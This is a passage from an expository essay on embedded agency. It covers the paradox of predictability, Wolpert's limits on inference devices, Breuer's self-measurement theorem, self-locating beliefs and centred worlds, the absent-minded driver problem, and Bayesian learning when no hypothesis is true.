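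Suppose the predictor needs one second more than the person spends calculating, and the person needs one second more than the predictor spends. If the predictor takes 10 seconds, the person needs 11, and the predictor then needs 12. Either can outlast an opponent whose time is limited, but no pair of times is enough for both. Scriven's premises may therefore describe a situation that could never arise.

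This objection does not apply if the predictor must reveal its answer at a set time, because however fast it calculates before then, the box only has to swap two colours afterwards. Ismael therefore uses the version with a revealed prediction, as do Rummens and Cuypers.

### Why the prediction fails

Rummens and Cuypers revived the debate in 2010 by separating external from embedded predictability. A universe is externally predictable if an observer outside it, who knows its laws and its state at one time, could predict everything that happens in it. Embedded predictability requires that some part of the universe could make these predictions. They argue that determinism guarantees external predictability but not embedded predictability.

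Their reason is easiest to see in equations. Let $U_0$ be the state of the universe at the start, $P$ the colour that the predictor enters, and $A$ the colour that the box flashes. If the universe is deterministic, the starting state fixes both colours:

$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0)$$

An observer outside the universe is right if her prediction $P^*$ equals $A$. Because $P^*$ is not an event in the universe, she can calculate $A$ and set $P^*$ equal to it. The predictor inside the universe is right only if $P = A$, but the laws and the starting state have already fixed both $P$ and $A$. Determinism does not guarantee that they are equal, and the wiring of the box makes them different in every case.

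The same account explains why prediction usually works. Every prediction has some physical effect on its subject, but the effect is usually too small to matter, as with Clairaut's forecast of Halley's comet.

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst accepts that the paradox depends on the prediction being a physical event, but he objects that this does not explain why a perfect predictor and a working box can't exist in the same universe. He cites the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who also thinks more explanation is needed.

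Ismael attributes the failure to interference, meaning that the prediction is itself one of the causes of the event. Anyone simulating the box needs to know what colour will go into it, but that colour is the result of the simulation. More information about the past does not help, because the past affects the flash only through the prediction. She compares this to asking a machine whether the answer it is about to display is "no", since either answer would make itself wrong.

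Ismael also argues that if perfect predictors were possible, something would have to go wrong every time one met a working box, just as a time traveller who tried to kill his grandfather would have to slip on a banana peel or find that his gun had jammed. Physicists know of such restrictions in spacetimes where a signal can return to its own past, but Ismael thinks it would be surprising to need them in an ordinary deterministic universe. Her argument from totality, described in the previous section, removes the need for them because it implies that no one inside the universe can know enough to be a perfect predictor.

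Dorst finds a gap in the argument from totality. A predictor that can't know the complete state of the universe could still guess it. If it guessed correctly and calculated without error, it would enter the right colour, which is impossible. The predictor's ignorance does not explain why it could never make this lucky guess.

Interference is a better explanation. A correct guess would also describe the predictor, including the colour it is about to enter, so the calculation would have to include its own result. If the box works, neither colour can be that result. A predictor with a correct guess must therefore miscalculate, fail to finish, or enter something other than what it calculated.

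Dorst's own explanation relies on Humeanism, the view that the laws of nature are the best summary of everything that ever happens. On this view, the laws partly depend on what the box will do, so a predictor with such a box in its future could not yet know them. Ismael defended a similar solution in a 2016 book and later gave it up. The Humean explanation seems unlikely here, because the predictor fails even if it knows every law that affects the box.

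Gijsbers rejects both Ismael's account and that of Rummens and Cuypers. According to Dorst, Gijsbers thinks the solution involves Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that consults it and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it runs forever". The box likewise does the opposite of what is predicted. But Turing's result is a limit on what computers can calculate, and even a predictor without that limit would fail to predict the box. Syrakos thinks the comparison does not explain the paradox at all.

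Syrakos argues that there is little to explain. In his example, you have to predict whether the last domino in a row will fall, and you signal your prediction by placing a heavy block. To signal "it will fall", you must put the block in front of the last domino, where it props the domino up. To signal "it will stand", you must put the block beyond the domino, where it does nothing. You cannot give a correct signal, even though you know all the rules of this small world.

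Dorst then removes the word "predict" from the instruction. You now have to prop the domino up and have it fall, or leave it without support and have it stand. Nobody would expect this to be possible or blame determinism for the failure. Dorst reports that the philosophers Garrett and Joaquin have also argued that a logical impossibility needs no explanation. He agrees that we can't demand an explanation but thinks we should prefer to have one, just as mathematicians who have proved a theorem may look for another proof that shows why it is true.

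Syrakos's answer is enough for the box by itself, because the instruction requires two colours to be the same when the wiring makes them different. The answer doesn't cover predictions that affect an event less directly, as in an election or a bank run. Rovelli also dismisses the paradoxical cases as self-contradictory instructions, but he thinks a prediction's interference with the event matters whether or not it leads to a paradox.

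### Hidden and revealed predictions

A prediction can interfere with an event only if the two are connected in some way. Suppose Ana enters "green" into the box, and Ben, who saw her do it, writes "red" in a notebook. Ben's prediction is correct, and writing it down doesn't affect the box because the box can't read the notebook. If he had entered "red" into the box in place of Ana's prediction, he would have been wrong. If an engineer added a camera and wired the box to oppose whatever Ben wrote, his prediction would no longer be hidden from the box, even if no person saw the page.

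Keeping a prediction secret may not be enough if the other side can work it out, as the person in Scriven's version does. But Ana can safely make some statements about the box even in public, such as that it will flash red if she enters green, and green if she enters red. She can be certain of both because they describe only how the box responds to each colour.

A revealed prediction can also be correct, depending on how the system responds to it. A box that receives one of two colours and flashes one of two colours can follow only four rules:

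| Rule | Told red, it flashes | Told green, it flashes | Correct public prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | red | red | red |
| Always green | green | green | green |
| Same colour | red | green | either |
| Opposite colour | green | red | none |

Rummens and Cuypers call a box that follows the "same colour" rule fatalist. They treat it as exceptional and expect that, in general, no correct prediction exists when an event depends on its own prediction. Counting the rules does not support this. With $n$ possible outcomes there are $n^n$ rules, and $(n-1)^n$ of them allow no correct prediction. The share of rules without a correct prediction is

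$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n$$

Suppose a rule determines the outcome from the public prediction. The share of possible rules that allow no correct prediction is 25% for two outcomes and rises towards about 37% as the number of outcomes grows, so at least 63% of rules allow one. The rules in real systems are not chosen at random, so these figures do not estimate how often forecasters can succeed. They show only that an outcome's dependence on the prediction does not usually make a correct prediction impossible.

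People are rarely as consistent as these boxes. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that someone who hears a prediction of their behaviour may reject it only under certain conditions, such as learning that the predictor is trying to manipulate them. Otherwise they may have no reason to object, and may simply do what they were already going to do.

### Forecasts that remain correct after people hear them

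Public forecasts often concern a probability or a quantity, which can change gradually. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability $p$ for an event, and the event's actual probability after the announcement is $f(p)$. The forecast is self-consistent if $f(p) = p$. If $f$ is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, at least one self-consistent forecast exists.

The proof starts from the fact that the actual probability $f(p)$ must lie between 0 and 1, so $f(0) - 0$ is at least zero and $f(1) - 1$ is at most zero. The difference $f(p) - p$ changes continuously between these two values, so it must be zero somewhere. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, used similar fixed-point arguments to show that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it.

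Turnout at an election is an example. Suppose that people are less likely to vote when they expect many others to, because their own vote seems less important. If the announced turnout is $t$, let the actual turnout be

$$f(t) = 80\% - 0.5\,t$$

In one example, a forecaster's announcement affects turnout, so that announcing $t$ produces a turnout of $80\% - 0.5\,t$. If she announces 60%, turnout is 50%. Announcing 50% would produce 55%, and announcing 55% would produce 52.5%. The correct forecast must equal the turnout it produces, so she solves $t = 80\% - 0.5\,t$ and gets about 53.3%.

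In this example, she could also approach the answer by repeated correction, because each error is half the size of the one before. This does not work if voters react more strongly. Suppose that for forecasts $t$ between 20% and 80%, actual turnout is $125\% - 1.5\,t$. The correct forecast is 50%, but if she starts with 52%, turnout is 47%. Announcing 47% would produce 54.5%, and announcing 54.5% would produce about 43%, so each correction takes her further from 50%. A correct forecast exists, but to find it she needs to know how people respond.

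There may be no correct forecast if the probability of an outcome jumps suddenly as the forecast changes. Suppose a box receives the announced probability that it will flash green, and it flashes green if that number is below 50% and red otherwise. An announcement below 50% makes green certain, and an announcement of 50% or more makes it impossible, so every announcement is wrong.

Now suppose that the box responds gradually, so that after an announcement of $p$ it flashes green with probability $1 - p$. An announcement of 50% is now correct. The reflective oracle from the first section avoids contradiction in a similar way, by sometimes answering at random. But a correct forecast may contain very little information, as in this case, where 50% does not help anyone guess the colour.

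There may also be more than one self-consistent forecast. If a respected analyst announces a 2% chance of a run on a bank, customers may stay calm and the chance may really be 2%. If she announces 90%, they may hurry to withdraw their money, and 90% may also be right. If both forecasts would be accurate, she can't use accuracy to choose between them, and her choice affects whether the bank survives.

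Some earlier arguments overlooked forecasts that account for their own effects. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, quotes a claim that a prediction about someone's future cannot account for the effect of their learning it. He replies that engineers already refute this with adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts to a system that is responding to it. Wolpert himself proved a narrower limit than the one claimed.

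### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert wanted a result that did not depend on any particular laws of nature or type of computer. He starts with a set $U$ of possible histories of the universe, each covering all of space and time. Anything that can vary from one history to another, such as the weather in London at noon, is a function on this set.

An inference device is a pair of such functions, $(X, Y)$. The setup function $X$ gives the device's setup in each history, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function $Y$ gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history.

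Let $\Gamma$ be the quantity in question, with at least two possible values. The device infers $\Gamma$ if, for each value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ such that in every history with that setup

$$Y(u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Gamma(u) = \gamma \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For each possible value of $\Gamma$, some setup must guarantee a correct answer to the question "Does $\Gamma$ have this value?"

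Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, illustrates this with a device that answers a question at 11 am about whether the sky will be cloudy at noon. He also gives an abstract example with only three histories. Applied to the weather, it looks like this:

| History | Question | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be cloudy? | yes | cloudy |
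| b | Will it be clear? | no | cloudy |
| c | Will it be cloudy? | no | clear |

The device infers the weather, because it answers both questions correctly in every history where they occur. But its correct answer in history b may not show much predictive ability, because in this small universe the sky is always cloudy when someone asks whether it will be clear, and a device that always answered "no" to that question would do just as well. Wolpert acknowledges that his definition is very generous and counts even accidentally correct answers. This makes his impossibility results stronger, since they hold even under such a low standard.

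The first result is that no device can infer its own conclusion. To see why, let $\Gamma$ be $Y$ itself, and ask whether it has the value −1, or in plain words, "Will your answer be no?" The correct answer is 1 when $Y$ is −1, and −1 when $Y$ is 1, so it is always $-Y$. To answer correctly, the device would need a setup for which

$$Y(u) = -Y(u)$$

in every history with that setup. This is impossible, because $Y$ is always 1 or −1 and never 0.

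A question can depend on the device's answer without mentioning the device. Suppose a lamp will be on at noon if the device answers "no" at 11 am, and off at noon if it answers "yes". Asking whether the lamp will be on at noon is then equivalent to asking whether the device will answer "no". Wolpert's result therefore covers the red and green box and any other lasting effect of the device's answer.

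Wolpert also proved that two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

The two devices, Alice and Bob, have conclusions $Y_A$ and $Y_B$. If Alice can infer Bob's conclusion, she has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Bob's answer yes?", so that $Y_A = Y_B$. If Bob can infer hers, he has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Alice's answer no?", so that $Y_B = -Y_A$. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history $Y_A = Y_B = -Y_A$, which is impossible.

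Either device may still be able to infer the other, but in any group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the rest. This limit depends on the devices being distinguishable. If one setup of Alice rules out some setup of Bob, the history used in the proof might not exist, and the two may be able to infer each other.

Adding more devices does not avoid these limits. Wolpert imagines Laplace building a second predictor for the questions the first cannot answer correctly, and then an overseer to choose between them. The overseer and all its predictors together form a single device, which cannot infer its own conclusion. The limits hold even with unlimited computing power, faster-than-light signals and a universe without chaos. Wolpert says this proves Laplace wrong "in a limited sense".

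The same proof applies to memory and observation, because the definition does not require the answer to come before the event. Even a device that receives the correct answer in advance can't always give it. If someone truthfully tells the device that it will answer "no" to the question "Will your answer be no?", its answer will still be wrong.

These theorems show that each device has at least one quantity it can't infer, but not that such quantities are common or important. They don't rule out a device that correctly predicts eclipses, tides, or tomorrow's weather. Wolpert notes that the limits often don't matter in practice, because we rarely want one device to answer every possible question. He also proved that for any quantity, including one that a particular device can't infer, some other device can infer it. For example, Ben could write in his notebook the colour that Ana could not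 correctly enter. This proof doesn't guarantee that we could build the other device, because Wolpert's devices are pairs of functions and some may be impossible to build.

### Breuer's theorem on measuring one's own state

Wolpert's proof depends on a yes-or-no question about the device's own answer. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), the physicist and philosopher Thomas Breuer proved without such a question that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains that observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the laws are deterministic.

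Breuer assumes that the whole system has at least two states that differ only outside the observer, and that the observer's records must be consistent with what they describe. A record is itself a state of the observer, so if it describes a state of the whole system, that state must include the observer in the recording state.

A world of three switches shows how the proof works. The observer consists of the first two switches, and each of its records is a combination of their positions. The states up-up-up and up-up-down differ only in the third switch, which is outside the observer.

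The observer's switches, the first two, are up in both states, so a record that describes either state must be up-up. The observer can use that record to identify one of the states, but not both. Any other record would be wrong about the observer itself. For example, if the observer used up-down to describe the state up-up-down, the record would show its second switch as down when that switch is up.

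With three switches, one could reach the same conclusion by counting, since two switches have only four combinations and three have eight. Counting is not enough for an infinite memory, which can have as many states as the whole system that contains it. Even then, the two assumptions in Breuer's proof rule out a separate record for each state of the system.

The observer can measure the third switch if the observer's second switch moves to match it. The state up-up-down then no longer occurs after the measurement, and the observer's record gives the third switch's correct position. But the second switch can no longer record anything else. For an observer to describe the whole system this way, everything outside the observer would have to match something inside it, which Breuer's first assumption excludes.

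Breuer's theorem allows an observer to measure particular things accurately, including parts of its own body. A second observer outside the system could distinguish states that the first cannot. If the two combined their records, they would form a larger observer, and the theorem would apply to any system that contained them both.

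## Knowing where and when one is

Even an agent with a complete description of its world, past and future, might not know what to do. It would also have to know which part of the description was about itself.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, but he never caught up. Finally he realized that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped and rearranged it.

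Perry had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with a name does not give an equivalent belief. If Perry had forgotten that he was John Perry, he could have believed that John Perry was making a mess and kept searching. A description has the same problem. If he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, believing that this philosopher was making a mess would stop him only if he also believed that he was that philosopher. The description might also be false, since he might have shaved and gone to a different store, and it would still be true that he was making a mess.

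Seeing the right person isn't enough either. Perry imagines that he sees himself in mirrors at the ends of the counter and mistakes his reflection for another shopper. He points at it and says, correctly, "He is making a mess," but then pushes his cart faster to catch the other shopper.

Words such as "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry called an indexical essential when replacing it spoils the explanation of what a person does. In his example about time, a professor believes all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but he stays in his office until he comes to believe that it starts now. In his example about place, two lost campers may agree with every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake is in front of them.

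Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is. The campers have the same beliefs about what the wilderness is like, but different self-locating beliefs.

### The two gods

Perry's shopper is ignorant of many things, so his case leaves open whether he only needs more facts. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) imagined two gods who have all the facts about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows all this, but neither knows which of the two he is.

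Lewis suggests that both gods see every part of the world equally well, so neither can tell from what he sees where he is or what he is throwing. Ordinary agents have a limited view, which helps them find out where they are. Lewis illustrates this with Perry's character Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens can read his own biography and a detailed account of the library without learning who or where he is. But he also knows what he can see at the moment. If he learns that exactly one person in the world has that view, and that this person is Lingens on the sixth floor, he can conclude that he is Lingens and that he is on the sixth floor.

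The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) notes that examples of this kind have to be strange, because most people can describe themselves in a way that fits nobody else. It therefore gives more weight to examples in which two people agree about the facts but act differently. In one of Perry's examples, a bear attacks a hiker while a second hiker watches. Both know which of them the bear is attacking. The first curls into a ball and the second runs for help.

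### Centred worlds

Philosophers often represent a belief by a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. The belief that Halley's comet returned in 1759 corresponds to the set of worlds in which it did. This method cannot represent what the gods don't know, since they have already narrowed the possibilities down to one world.

Lewis's solution was to represent beliefs by sets of centred worlds, an idea he adapted from W. V. Quine. A centred world is a possible world with a position marked in it. Philosophers usually write it as $\langle w,t,i\rangle$, for a world, a time and an individual. If $F$ is a property, such as being on the tallest mountain, the belief "I am $F$" corresponds to the set

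$$\{\langle w,t,i\rangle : i \text{ has } F \text{ at } t \text{ in } w\}$$

Each god has to choose between two centred worlds with the same $w$ and $t$ but different individuals at the centre. Any belief about the world alone includes both or neither, while the belief "I live on the tallest mountain" includes only one.

Centred worlds also matter for decisions. In an example from Lewis, Lingens has worked out that he is one of two amnesiacs. One is in the Stanford library, where the way out is down, and the other is in Harvard's Widener Library, where the way out is up. If both go down, only the man at Stanford gets out. The same world is then good for Lingens if he is at Stanford and bad if he is at Widener, so he has to assign probabilities and values to positions within worlds. If he is 70% confident that he is at Stanford, and escaping matters equally in either library, he should go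 down.

Lewis thought that decision theory would need very little change beyond this. That is true of a choice made at one moment, but revising self-locating beliefs over time is harder. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, an agent that learns something becomes certain of it and never loses that certainty. At 11:30 the professor is certain that it is not yet noon, but half an hour later he has to give up this belief, which the rule does not allow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now generally agree that the rule needs to be changed or supplemented, but not on how. Namjoong Kim, for example, proposed matching beliefs across days, so that an agent's confidence on Thursday that it rained yesterday equals its confidence on Wednesday that it is raining today.

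The POMDP update from the first section avoids this difficulty because it allows for movement between observations, so a robot that was certain it was in the east corridor can become certain it is in the west one. But the robot has to register each step as it happens. Lewis describes an insomniac who lies awake all night without keeping track of the time. He may know everything about that night, including how long he will be awake, and still not know whether it is now 3:49.

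### Placing the agent on the map

In *The Situated Self* (2007), Ismael explains what self-locating beliefs do by comparing an agent's model of the world to a map. Even a map that shows where everything is won't help a traveller get anywhere unless she knows where she is on it and which way she is facing. She can't learn this from more detail on the map. She has to connect the map with what she sees and how she can move, and keep updating that connection as she goes.

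The hospital robot needs only three numbers to make this connection, its two coordinates and its heading. Suppose its map puts the charger 20 metres east and 15 metres north of the main entrance, and the robot is 20 metres east and 5 metres north. The charger is then 10 metres due north of the robot. The robot has to turn left if it is facing east and right if it is facing west, although the map is the same in both cases. It can convert any position on the map into a turn and a distance in this way. It can also do the reverse, such as marking a spill on the map when its camera detects one two metres ahead.

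A map can be accurate without showing where it is. Lewis points out that a portable map with no dot marking its own location doesn't give a false picture of the countryside, whereas a map that omits the railways does. A printed dot would be useful only on a map that stays in one place.

### Whether action depends on self-locating beliefs

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that action requires self-locating beliefs, as they had in their book *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). They explain actions without mentioning such beliefs. Suppose that Mike's trousers are on fire. Mike and his friend Andy both believe that Mike's trousers are on fire, and both want Mike to drop to the ground and roll. Only Mike rolls, and Cappelen and Dever attribute the difference to ability, since only Mike can directly make Mike roll. They also imagine a god who can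 close a door just by thinking "the door is closed", and who never needs a belief about who or where he is.

Cappelen and Dever have a separate objection to Perry's example. Suppose a shopper is looking for Clark Kent, to tell him that he is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman. When the shopper learns that Kent and Superman are the same person, he stops searching and speaks to Superman. His behaviour changes as suddenly as Perry's did, but his new belief isn't about himself. Philosophers since Gottlob Frege have studied how someone can know one thing under two names without realizing it. Cappelen and Dever think that whatever solves this older puzzle will also solve Perry's. Ofra Magidor likewise calls the special status of self-locating beliefs a myth, and her main target is Lewis's claim that such beliefs require centred worlds.

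Ability explains the fire example but not the supermarket example. All along, Perry was able to straighten his sack and wanted the mess to stop, but then a belief of his changed. Cappelen and Dever could say that he learned that John Perry was the messy shopper, but this would have led him to straighten the sack only if he believed that he was John Perry.

A thought about oneself need not use the word "I". Ruth Millikan imagined creatures that each have a private name for themselves, such as "JP", and use it only for such thoughts. The name works because it is connected to the creature's own body. When JP thinks that JP's trousers are on fire, JP rolls on the ground to put the fire out.

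The example of the god does not apply to embedded agents. He can act on every part of the world equally well, so his position makes no difference to what he can do. An embedded agent can move only its own parts, and the effect of moving them depends on where they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly replies that even if such a god is possible, human beings may be unable to act intentionally without self-locating attitudes. *Indexicals* (2017) claims more strongly that any intentional action is the conclusion of practical reasoning, and that an indexical is an essential part of this conclusion.

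Andreas Stokke separates the claim that intentional action requires self-locating thoughts from the claim that such thoughts require a new theory of belief. The critics have a better case against the second claim. Perry himself did not use centred worlds. He distinguished the state a believer is in from what she believes. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, which leads each of them to check their own cart. But each believes something different, because each belief is about a different person.

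### The block in front of me

An agent can act on self-locating information without a map. Lewis allowed that someone can think about a thing through its relation to them, so one of his gods can think about "the mountain I live on top of" without knowing which mountain it is. Similarly, a robot with a distance sensor on its front can follow the rule "if the block in front of me is less than a metre away, turn left", because the sensor's position on its body determines what "in front of me" refers to. Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that plays a video game, picks out objects this way.

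Such rules save memory and calculation. One rule covers every block the robot encounters, in any building. A wrong estimate of the robot's position cannot cause an error, because the rule doesn't use a position estimate.

But the robot loses track of individual objects. If it turns away and back, it cannot tell whether the block in front of it is the same one. It also cannot plan a route to a charger on another floor, which none of its sensors can detect. It could remember where objects are relative to itself, but these records go out of date whenever it moves. A robot that stores 50 objects by distance and direction has to revise all 50 directions when it turns, while a robot with a map revises only its own heading.

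The same happens with time. As Perry points out, someone who keeps track of a meeting goes from believing "it will begin" to "it is beginning" to "it has begun", and should first prepare, then move, then apologize. Rip Van Winkle slept for twenty years and woke up still believing he was a young man.

Information of this kind is also harder to share. If one robot reports "there is a spill in front of me" and another stores the sentence unchanged, the second will expect a spill in front of itself. People routinely make the necessary conversion, so someone who hears "my trousers are on fire" fetches water for the speaker. If the robots have the same map, the first can avoid the need for conversion by sending the spill's coordinates, as long as it knows its own position well enough to work them out.

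### The absent-minded driver

An agent can have a good map and still be unable to tell which of two points it has reached. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, described a driver going home from a bar. He has to take the second exit from the highway to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous district, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) calls this absentmindedness, which it defines as being unable to recall whether one has been in the same situation before. According to *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), agents that simulate their own interaction before acting can have the same problem.

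The driver cannot plan to do different things at the two exits, because he can't tell them apart. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always drives on he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. Suppose he drives on with probability $p$ at each exit. He then gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$, so the plan is worth

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

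This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. He could carry out the plan by rolling a die at each exit and driving on unless it shows a 5 or a 6.

Now he reaches an exit and thinks again. On 300 such trips he would arrive at the first exit 300 times and at the second 200 times, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. He considers driving on with a new probability $q$, both here and at any later exit. This is worth $4q - 3q^2$ if he is at the first exit and $4(1-q) + q$, or $4 - 3q$, if he is at the second. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

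$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4q - 3q^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3q)$$

At $q = 2/3$, his original plan, this comes to 1.6. It peaks at 1.8 when $q = 1/3$, so he seems to have a reason to exit more often than he planned. Yet he has learned nothing, since he knew when he set out that he would reach an exit. If he had used $q = 1/3$ from the start, he would have averaged only 1 per trip.

Piccione and Rubinstein regarded this conflict between the plan and the later calculation as a paradox. In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that there is no inconsistency. They argued that a driver at an exit controls only what he does there, so he should treat his choice at the other exit as fixed. If he is at the first exit and drives on, he will follow the plan at the second, which gives him a 1/3 chance of getting 4 and a 2/3 chance of getting 1, an average of 2.

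| Choice now | At the first exit (probability 3/5) | At the second exit (probability 2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Drive on | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Both choices are worth 1.6, and so is any random mixture of them. The driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

The earlier calculation was wrong because it changed his choice at both exits but kept a probability that depended on the old plan. A driver who drove on only 1/3 of the time would reach the second exit less often, so his probability of being at the first would be 3/4. The figure of 1.6 is an average over arrivals at exits, so it counts a trip twice if he reaches the second exit, and only those trips pay anything. It therefore doesn't mean that his prospects have improved from 4/3.

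For these payoffs, 2/3 is the only probability that passes this test. If he plans to drive on with probability $p$, his probability of being at the first exit is $1/(1+p)$. The expected payoff is $4p/(1+p)$ from exiting now and $(4-2p)/(1+p)$ from driving on, and these are equal only when $p = 2/3$. A driver who could not randomize would have no stable plan. If he always drove on, he would think he was equally likely to be at either exit, and exiting would look better. If he always exited, he would know he was at the first exit, and driving on would look better.

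The reply also depends on how he assigns probabilities to being at each exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) use the same method in a companion note, where a passenger who always passes one point and passes another half the time assigns them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) states the general rule, which divides the probability of reaching a point by the expected number of visits to all the points the agent can't tell apart. For the driver, this gives the first exit a probability of $1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5$.

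A rival rule gives each complete trip its probability under the plan, then divides this equally among the exits the driver reaches on that trip. He leaves at the first exit on 1/3 of trips and reaches the second on 2/3, so his probability of being at the first is $1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3$. If he treats his choice at the other exit as fixed, driving on is now worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, so he would abandon the plan. Under this rule, he keeps to the plan only if he assumes that he will choose the same way at both exits and recalculates the probabilities to match. He then counts each trip once, as he did in the bar, and again finds that the best probability of driving on is 2/3.

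Even under Aumann and colleagues' rule, a plan can pass the test without being the best one. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. Always driving on is worth 2, and it passes because the driver never has a reason to exit. Always exiting is worth only 1, but it passes too. A driver with this plan knows he is at the first exit and expects that if he drove on, he would leave at the second and get 0. He can find the better plan only by considering both exits together.

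## Learning in a world too large to model

The absent-minded driver has a correct map of the highway and only has to find his place on it. Most agents have no such map, and a common argument holds that an embedded agent can never have one. The agent is smaller than its world. An exact model of that world would have to contain the agent and the model stored in the agent's memory, and that inner model would have to contain another, and so on without end.

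The last step is wrong, because a text can contain a complete description of itself. Here is an example:

*Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows this instruction prints the instruction. The same words serve once as an order and once as material to copy, so the instruction doesn't need an endless series of copies. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, and a program can use the same trick to obtain its own text and calculate with it.

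A part can even contain a full description of the whole. The rules of the Game of Life can be stated in a few sentences. If the grid starts with one small pattern, the rules and the pattern determine everything that happens on it, including the behaviour of any agent that appears there. That agent could store the rules and the pattern and have plenty of memory left.

### Description length, memory and running time

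Having a description of the world is different from being able to use it. The size argument conflates the length of the description, the memory needed to use it and the time this takes.

The description length of a world is the number of bits in the shortest program that generates it. Some very large worlds have short descriptions, but most don't, because there are too few short programs. Of all possible grids of a million cells, fewer than one in a thousand have a description more than 10 bits shorter than a plain list of the cells. So in nearly all grids of this size, an agent that occupies a tenth of the cells cannot store an exact description of the grid. Nobody knows whether our universe has a short description.

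Even with a short description, an agent needs memory for its calculations, though it can often use less memory by taking more time. Suppose a short formula gives the starting grid, and the agent wants to know the state of one cell 10 steps later. It can store the 21 by 21 block that determines the answer and update it step by step, which takes 1,330 cell updates and memory for 441 cells. It can also work backwards by finding the nine cells that determine the answer, then the nine that determine each of those, and forgetting each result after using it. It then needs only a few notes for each of the 10 steps, but must look up starting cells $9^{10}$ times, or about 3.5 billion.

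Time is the hardest limit to overcome. An agent made of cells needs several steps of the grid for each step of its own calculation. If it takes 10 steps to simulate one step of the whole grid, then after a million steps its simulation has only reached step 100,000, and it keeps falling further behind. The agent can use shortcuts to predict some grids, such as one that repeats every 12 steps. But the Game of Life can run any computer program, so no shortcut works for every grid.

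The size argument is therefore too strong as a claim about descriptions. An embedded agent might have an exactly correct theory of its world and still be unable to work out what the theory implies about tomorrow. MIRI calls uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs logical uncertainty. It makes Bayesian learning difficult because the agent must judge each hypothesis by the probability it assigned to what happened, and the agent may be unable to calculate that probability. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, logical induction. The usual Bayesian standard requires that no set of bets guarantee the agent a loss, whereas logical induction considers only bets that someone could find by a fairly quick calculation.

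### What Bayesian learning guarantees

Suppose that the agent can at least calculate what each of its hypotheses predicts. It gives hypothesis $h$ a prior probability $\pi(h)$, and $h$ gives a probability $h(x)$ to each sequence of observations $x$. The agent's own probability for $x$ is the weighted average $m(x) = \sum_h \pi(h)\,h(x)$. Since this sum includes the term $\pi(h)\,h(x)$, it can't be smaller than that term. Taking logarithms gives

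$$-\ln m(x) \;\le\; -\ln h(x) + \ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

The quantity $-\ln m(x)$ is the agent's total loss, which grows whenever the agent gives a low probability to something that then happens. If $h$ has a prior probability of 1/1000, the agent's total loss never exceeds that of $h$ by more than $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, however long the agent predicts.

This inequality is most useful under realizability, when one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Then the agent's total disadvantage against someone who knew the truth from the start has a fixed limit, so its average disadvantage per observation shrinks towards zero. Without realizability the inequality still holds, but it only compares the agent with the best of its wrong hypotheses. According to MIRI, the agent's probabilities may then be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages and hidden causes may be poor, and its beliefs may oscillate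 forever.

A coin shows how this happens. The coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the agent starts with equal odds, then after $H$ heads and $T$ tails

$$\ln(\text{odds for } 60\%) = (H - T)\,\ln 1.5$$

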